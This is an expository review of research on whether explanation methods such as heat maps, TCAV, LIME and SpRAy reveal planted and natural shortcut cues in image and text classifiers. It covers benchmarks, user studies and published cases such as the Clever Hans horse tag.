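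The other network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77 percent of the variation in the network's estimates to actual age and under 1 percent to all other concepts combined. After age, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest. Older people are more often retired, so a probe could recover employment status from any network that estimates age well.

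The researchers took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two checks. In one, they compared the network's errors on two matched samples, one where a concept was correlated with age and one where it no longer was. They could do this for six concepts, and the average error differed between the samples by at most 0.07 years. They couldn't do it for employment status because the youngest age groups included no retired people.

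The other check was a conditional independence test of whether the network's estimate still carries information about a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. Three concepts passed the significance threshold. All three were among ICON's top five, and one was also among the probe's top five.

That is a clear advantage for ICON, but it depends partly on a strict threshold of 0.00625. Blood pressure, which was on both lists, narrowly missed it with a p-value of 0.0065. Household income, which was only on the probe's list, missed it with a p-value of 0.011. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, with no correction for multiple tests, the check would have supported four of ICON's five concepts and three of the probe's.

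The test also resembles ICON in crediting a concept only for what the other concepts can't explain. This reduces false alarms but could hide a real shortcut. If every arthritic knee had a tag and no healthy knee did, no method of this kind could tell whether the network had used the tag or the diagnosis.

ICON did better than the probe on inserted artifacts, brain scans, and simulated images where the researchers could calculate each concept's true importance. The ranking of these two methods seems to transfer, although the evidence comes from the team that designed one of them. The researchers left the concept activation methods out of the brain-scan study because those methods couldn't score the mixed list of concepts on one scale. Success rates also can't be compared, because the true importance of each concept in the brain-scan networks is unknown.

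### Cues found in news and cues written into it

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares planted and natural cues, but it tests whether models learn the cues, not whether explanations reveal them. The models are misinformation detectors, which classify news items and social media posts as true or false.

The researchers examined four cues already present in the texts: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. In each dataset, they used a separate classifier to label every text for the cue. They then split the data so that the cue pointed to one answer in training and the opposite answer in testing. For example, most false items might be negative in sentiment in the training set and positive in the test set.

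For the inserted cues, the researchers had the language model Llama 3 rewrite the texts to be positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in wording. They also had it write like an old or young author, or like a man or a woman. They again reversed the cue between training and testing.

The table shows average accuracy for detectors based on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The figures for natural cues are simple averages across datasets, 15 for sentiment and 16 for the others.

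| Cue | Origin | Accuracy in ordinary test | Accuracy with cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Already in texts | 81% | 57% |
| Style | Already in texts | 82% | 73% |
| Topic | Already in texts | 82% | 73% |
| Perplexity | Already in texts | 81% | 54% |
| Sentiment | Rewritten | 80% | 19% |
| Tone | Rewritten | 80% | 7% |
| Word choice | Rewritten | 80% | 6% |
| Author's age | Rewritten | 80% | 75% |
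| Author's gender | Rewritten | 80% | 74% |

Sentiment allows the closest comparison because it appears in both natural and planted forms. Reversing it lowered the score by 24 points when it was already in the texts and by 61 when Llama 3 had written it in. One likely reason is that a rewritten text is more plainly positive or negative. Expert readers agreed with the intended labels for sentiment, tone and word choice with an average kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels for natural sentiment come from a classifier that makes mistakes, and many news items have no strong sentiment.

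Llama 3's attempts to imitate an author's age and gender had little effect on accuracy. Readers' agreement with the intended labels was close to chance (kappa = 0.04), so the model had hardly inserted these cues.

The effects of the natural cues also varied much more from one dataset to another. Reversing style lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 14.1 percent on one dataset, left it unchanged on five others and raised it from 71.4 to 92.9 percent on another. Some of this variation probably comes from very small test sets, since 71.4 and 92.9 percent match 10 and 13 correct answers out of 14.

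Even the natural cues here are only partly natural. Wan and colleagues found that true and false items in the original datasets were largely similar in sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. These features were already in the data, but the researchers produced the strong correlations by the way they divided it, as with the autumn photographs that Yang and colleagues used.

The ranking of detectors depended on which cue the researchers inserted. Of the five detectors trained on the data, the one based on DeBERTa was the most accurate when they reversed the inserted sentiment and the least accurate when they reversed tone or word choice. Two large language models that received only a prompt were barely affected, but they had no opportunity to learn the shortcut because they had not been trained on the altered texts. Their ordinary accuracy was also only 54 and 59 percent. Both facts weaken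 Wan and colleagues' conclusion that such models rely on deeper meaning.

### Benchmarks for removing shortcuts

There is more evidence about methods that make a model stop using a shortcut, usually after someone has identified it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined how 22 such methods performed on different benchmarks. The usual score is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, such as arthritic knees without a tag.

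The benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. In previously published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Waterbirds consists of birds that researchers pasted onto land or water backgrounds, while NICO++ is the photograph collection from which Yang and colleagues took their autumn scenes. Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

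- Ordinary training must produce a model that does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must receive different scores.
- The benchmark must agree most with others that pose a similar problem.

To measure similarity, they train one model normally and another that gives more weight to rare groups, so that the shortcut helps it less. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels in the worst group:

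K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model) ]

A high K means that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder. K depends on how strong the correlation is, how easily the model can learn the cue and how easily it can learn the real task, so it reflects both what Hermann and colleagues call predictivity and what they call availability.

The ImageNetBG benchmark met none of the three conditions. Accuracy hardly differed between its groups (standard deviation 0.65 points), and the methods' scores were almost as close together (2.16). MultiNLI met the first two conditions but not the third. Waterbirds and Citybirds did best on the third. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a check, by copying Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the similarity between the two may explain part of their success.

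Bell and colleagues report values of K that allow a comparison of planted and natural cues, although they do not separate the two themselves. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 1.35 for CheXpert, a collection of real chest X-rays, and −0.47 for NICO++, another natural collection. By this measure, CheXpert is much closer to Waterbirds than to NICO++, so the origin of a cue seems to matter less than how difficult it makes the task.

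They advise calculating K for a new dataset and choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the nearest K. For CheXpert, that benchmark is Citybirds. The method that did best on Citybirds reached 73.95 percent on the worst group of X-rays, and the best method on CheXpert reached 75.08 percent, so the planted backgrounds led to a good choice for a natural problem. For MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the nearest benchmark was a set of handwritten digits with added colour. The method that did best on the digits reached 72.31 percent on MetaShift, compared with 80.00 percent for the best method there. The two datasets were not very close in K, which was 0.80 for the digits and 0.18 for MetaShift.

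Tests on eight datasets compared the advice to choose the method that does best on the nearest benchmark with two alternatives, which were to choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The advice did best on five datasets, including one tie. Its average accuracy over the eight was 71.8 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for averaging over the valid benchmarks and 71.5 percent for averaging over all of them. It fell behind averaging over the valid benchmarks because a large loss on MetaShift outweighed its gains on other datasets.

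The engineer can't follow this advice before she finds the tag, because calculating K requires knowing which films have one. The results are also about removal, so they don't show which heat map would find the tag. They do suggest that when she chooses a planted test, matching its difficulty to her data may matter more than making the cue look natural.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) combined finding spurious correlations with removing them. They used artificial and real image datasets, but in both they arranged the spurious correlation themselves, made it very strong, and kept training data scarce. Some removal methods need to know which images carry the cue. Delzer and Bender ran each of these twice, once with correct labels and once with labels obtained through Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy),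 which clusters the heat maps of many images to reveal different strategies that a network has learned.

SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very rare counterexamples, which limits its use where people most need it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistently successful removal method, does not need such labels. It breaks the correlation by generating altered versions of the training images and adding them to the data.

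Rare counterexamples also made it hard to choose between models. If the cue points to the correct label in 98 percent of 200 validation images, only four images can show whether a model has stopped relying on the cue, and each one changes the measured accuracy on those four by 25 points. Planted tests with many counterexamples avoid this problem, so they can make finding and removing a shortcut look easier than it is.

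### When planted and natural results disagree

If a method does well on planted cues and badly on natural ones, it may be worse at detecting natural cues, or researchers may be wrong about which natural cues networks use. Suppose a method flags 90 percent of the cues that a network uses and 5 percent of those it doesn't. Researchers then test it on 100 natural cues that they believe networks rely on, but the networks actually use only 45 of them. The method will flag about 43 of the 100 (0.9 × 45 + 0.05 × 55). Its success rate seems to have fallen from 90 to 43 percent, although it works as well on natural cues as on planted ones. It would get the same score if the networks used all 100 cues and it detected only 43 percent of them.

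This may explain some of the decline in Plumb and colleagues' experiment. Networks trained on photographs probably have natural blindspots as well as the planted ones. If a method groups a natural blindspot with a planted one, the planted one may count as missed, even though the network fails on every image in the group. The researchers also point out that a network may fail on only part of a planted group, such as some kinds of zebra picture. A method that correctly returns only that part can lose credit for leaving out the rest.

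The skin images offer a way to separate the two explanations. ISIC 2019 originally included 795 images with a natural microscope-lens artifact, which Rane and colleagues removed before inserting their own. Researchers could train some networks with natural lenses on melanoma images and others with inserted lenses, keeping the frequency and purity the same. They could then measure each network's reliance on the lens by adding one to clean images, and run the same explanation methods on both groups. If the methods found the inserted lenses more often even when both groups relied on their lenses equally, the gap could not be due to networks failing to use the natural ones.

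## What people find when they debug with explanations

A heat map can closely match the known location of a planted cue, and the person reading it may still miss the model's fault. To find the fault, the reader has to notice the highlighted area and realise that it shouldn't matter to the task. Researchers who plant a cue and score the maps themselves skip both steps. Other studies have given explanations to people who did not build the model and recorded what they concluded.

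### Quality testers and dog breeds

In their 2020 paper, which also contains the test with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported experience with machine learning. The model sorted dogs into ten breeds. To make a defective version, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

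| Heat map | Normal model: median (mean) | Model relying on backgrounds: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

The researchers conclude that participants were unsure about the defective model. Participants did reject a model trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2, but mostly cited its wrong predictions as the reason. A model that relies on backgrounds makes few mistakes on pictures with the expected backgrounds, so its predictions give little warning. Most participants said that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

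With integrated gradients, participants rated the defective model slightly higher than the normal one. In the test with birds and dogs, the same method came closest to the ideal map of the 15 methods tested, with a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad. The two experiments used different networks and pictures, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that the method with the best score on a planted cue will help people most.

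The results for the gradient and SmoothGrad look better than the researchers' conclusion suggests, since the median rating fell by two points. However, no group rated the models without heat maps, and participants may have distrusted the defective model's pictures themselves, which showed dogs cut out and placed on new backgrounds.

### With and without a warning

In their 2022 blinded study, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only predictions. They also randomly chose which of the 200 participants to tell about possible spurious signals. About half had trained a model before. Only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field, so many knew less than the engineer in the X-ray example would.

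Participants again judged dog-breed classifiers, this time by how likely they were to recommend them for deployment. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
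| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers say that only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the defective model. They don't define a cut-off for rejection, but this group's median of 2 is the only median for the defective model below the scale's midpoint, and they mark it as statistically significant. In the 2020 study, they interpreted medians of 2 as uncertainty.

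Even among people who had no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating for the defective model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as significant too. An engineer who felt this unsure might investigate further or approve the model anyway. We can't tell from a rating which she would do, or whether she had any idea what was wrong.

It is also unclear whether the warning helped TCAV users tell the two models apart. Their median rating was one point lower for the defective model than for the normal one, whether or not they knew about the signals. The warning lowered both medians by a point, so it may just have made users more suspicious of both models. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, because a few changed answers can move a median by a whole point.

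A person who sees a TCAV chart with a bar for hospital tags already knows to consider the tags as a possible fault, whereas a person with a heat map has to recognise the tag in a pattern of bright and dark pixels and decide that it is more than noise. TCAV would lose this advantage in a search for an unknown fault.

People may struggle to find a model's mistakes even when an explanation describes the model exactly. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had this difficulty with a linear model of house prices, although they could see its coefficients.

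### Snow behind the wolves

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME reported a much more encouraging result. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students a classifier that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually detected snow. All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

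Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier. At least 13 of the 15 students who had not mentioned it at first did so on the second attempt. Some might have done so without LIME, because they were looking at the same ten photographs again with the same questions in mind. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how many.

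The task was easier in several ways than the one in the blinded study. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two mistakes were a strong hint, since nearly half the students had suspected the background before seeing any explanation. The researchers also asked how the classifier worked, which encourages people to look for a rule. Someone deciding whether to recommend a model can answer without forming a theory of how it works.

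The husky classifier is one of the best-known examples of an explanation exposing a shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues mention it among the demonstrations that made these methods look effective. Ribeiro and colleagues created the shortcut on purpose by training the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The snow occurred naturally in the photographs, but its correlation with wolves was as artificial as a planted tag's.

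### Names and headers in newsgroup posts

In a less famous experiment from the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues studied natural shortcuts in a standard collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism, where authors' names and header lines help predict the topic. A classifier trained on these posts scored 94.0 percent on other posts from the collection but only 57.3 percent on websites about the same two subjects. After the researchers removed many misleading words from the training data, a second classifier scored 88.6 percent on the posts and 69.0 percent on the websites.

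Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations of both classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. With LIME and a set of posts selected to cover the most important words, they chose the better classifier 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The worse classifier was the more accurate one on the original collection.

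Another group of workers saw explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to delete before retraining. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, participants looked at many mistakes on this collection without noticing its problems. This suggests the explanations revealed something the mistakes alone did not, although the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

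These are the best results here for explanations of natural shortcuts. The cues suited the method because each was a separate word that a person could recognise as irrelevant to religion. The workers also knew more than the engineer does, since one group had a better model for comparison and the other was told to find words that didn't belong.

The paper's simulated experiments go further and assume that a person would recognise an artificial feature shown in an explanation. In one, the researchers added ten such features to product reviews and programmed simulated users to distrust every one that appeared in an explanation. This can test whether an explanation displays the features.

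### Describing where a model fails

Blindspot discovery methods rely on people to describe what the images in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step on a network's naturally occurring errors. The network detected objects in MS-COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that Plumb and colleagues had used.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the network's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for new pictures that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object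 in general.

They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51 percent of these were correct. The share was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Plumb and colleagues had found the opposite order on planted blindspots in the same collection, with PlaneSpot ahead of Domino. The ranking may have changed when the errors were natural and people had to interpret them. But the gap between the two methods was not significant in the study with people. The measures also differed, since Plumb and colleagues measured how many known blindspots a method found and Johnson and colleagues measured how many of people's descriptions were right. Nobody had a complete list of the network's natural blindspots, so the 73 percent doesn't measure how many went unnoticed.

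A description could fit a group well and still be wrong. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60 percent of descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61 percent for all groups from the two methods. The methods search for similar images on which the network makes many errors, which can produce a misleading sample. Suppose a network misses 30 percent of stop signs, both in snow and elsewhere. A method might return 20 missed signs in snow, and "stop signs in snow" would describe every image, although the network does no worse in snow.

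People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students examined each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 percent, they gave three different descriptions. So the result of debugging depends partly on who does it, and a score computed from the images alone can't capture that. Johnson and colleagues advise users to test their descriptions on new data before acting on them.

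### A source tag on horse photographs

Researchers have also used explanations to discover shortcuts they had not planted. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that people long believed could count. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels.

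One of the two classifiers used an older technique than deep networks. For some horse photographs, its heat maps highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag printed there, which nobody had reported before. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The heat maps of the other classifier, a deep network, highlighted horses and riders, and removing the tag hardly affected its output.

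This is strong evidence that a heat map can reveal a natural shortcut to people who aren't looking for it. But like the marks that researchers plant, the tag is printed, small and unrelated to the animal. It was also common. About one horse photograph in five had it, so the chance of seeing at least one tag in 20 randomly chosen photographs is about 99 percent (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only one X-ray in 100 had a hospital tag, an engineer who looked at 50 heat maps would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing a tagged film.

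The same paper documents a shortcut that people missed. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the edges of photographs that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs, the filled area was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. The researchers didn't notice this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They discovered it only when they clustered the maps with SpRAy and the aeroplane maps separated into distinct groups. Changing how they filled the edges strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the filled areas.

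The heat maps must have contained some sign of the padding, because clustering them revealed it. The pattern was hard to see because it was spread along the edges and looked like sky. Unlike Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, SpRAy needed no examples of defective models to detect the padding, only many heat maps from one network and a person to interpret the clusters.

### Published cases and missed ones

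There are many other cases. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps of Covid-19 classifiers, for example, highlighted areas outside the lungs. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists shortcuts from fields including image recognition and medicine. Such lists show that models learn natural shortcuts, and individual cases show that explanations can expose them. We can't use them to calculate how often explanations succeed, because we would also need to know how many shortcuts people looked for and missed.

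Fifty published discoveries could come from 60 defective models, a success rate of 83 percent, or from 5,000, a success rate of 1 percent. The published record would look the same in either case. Researchers missed the aeroplane padding when they looked through the maps by hand, and we know about it only because a second method found it.

Published cases also overrepresent the shortcuts that are easiest to find. Suppose that 500 models rely on a visible mark and 500 on a diffuse cue, and that people with heat maps find 80 percent of the marks and 5 percent of the diffuse cues. They would report 400 marks and 25 diffuse cues, so about 94 percent of the published shortcuts would be visible marks, although marks make up only half of the real ones. Tests with planted cues designed to resemble the published cases would repeat this bias and make the methods look better than they are.

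It can be hard to tell how much an explanation contributed to a discovery. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* notes that researchers have often identified shortcuts in retrospect. Its example is a group of networks that seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins but had largely memorised the molecules. Researchers established this using both explanations and control calculations, so the case does not show that explanations alone would have been enough.

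A fair estimate of how well people find natural shortcuts with explanations would start with models whose shortcuts had already been confirmed by other means. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues trained are possible candidates, because changing how the disease was distributed between hospitals revealed their shortcut without a heat map. Researchers could mix these networks with others trained on balanced data, give them all to radiologists or engineers who did not know about the difference, and count the shortcuts they found and the sound models they rejected. These false alarms need counting because an engineer who investigates a bright corner of a heat map and finds nothing wrong is unlikely to publish the result.
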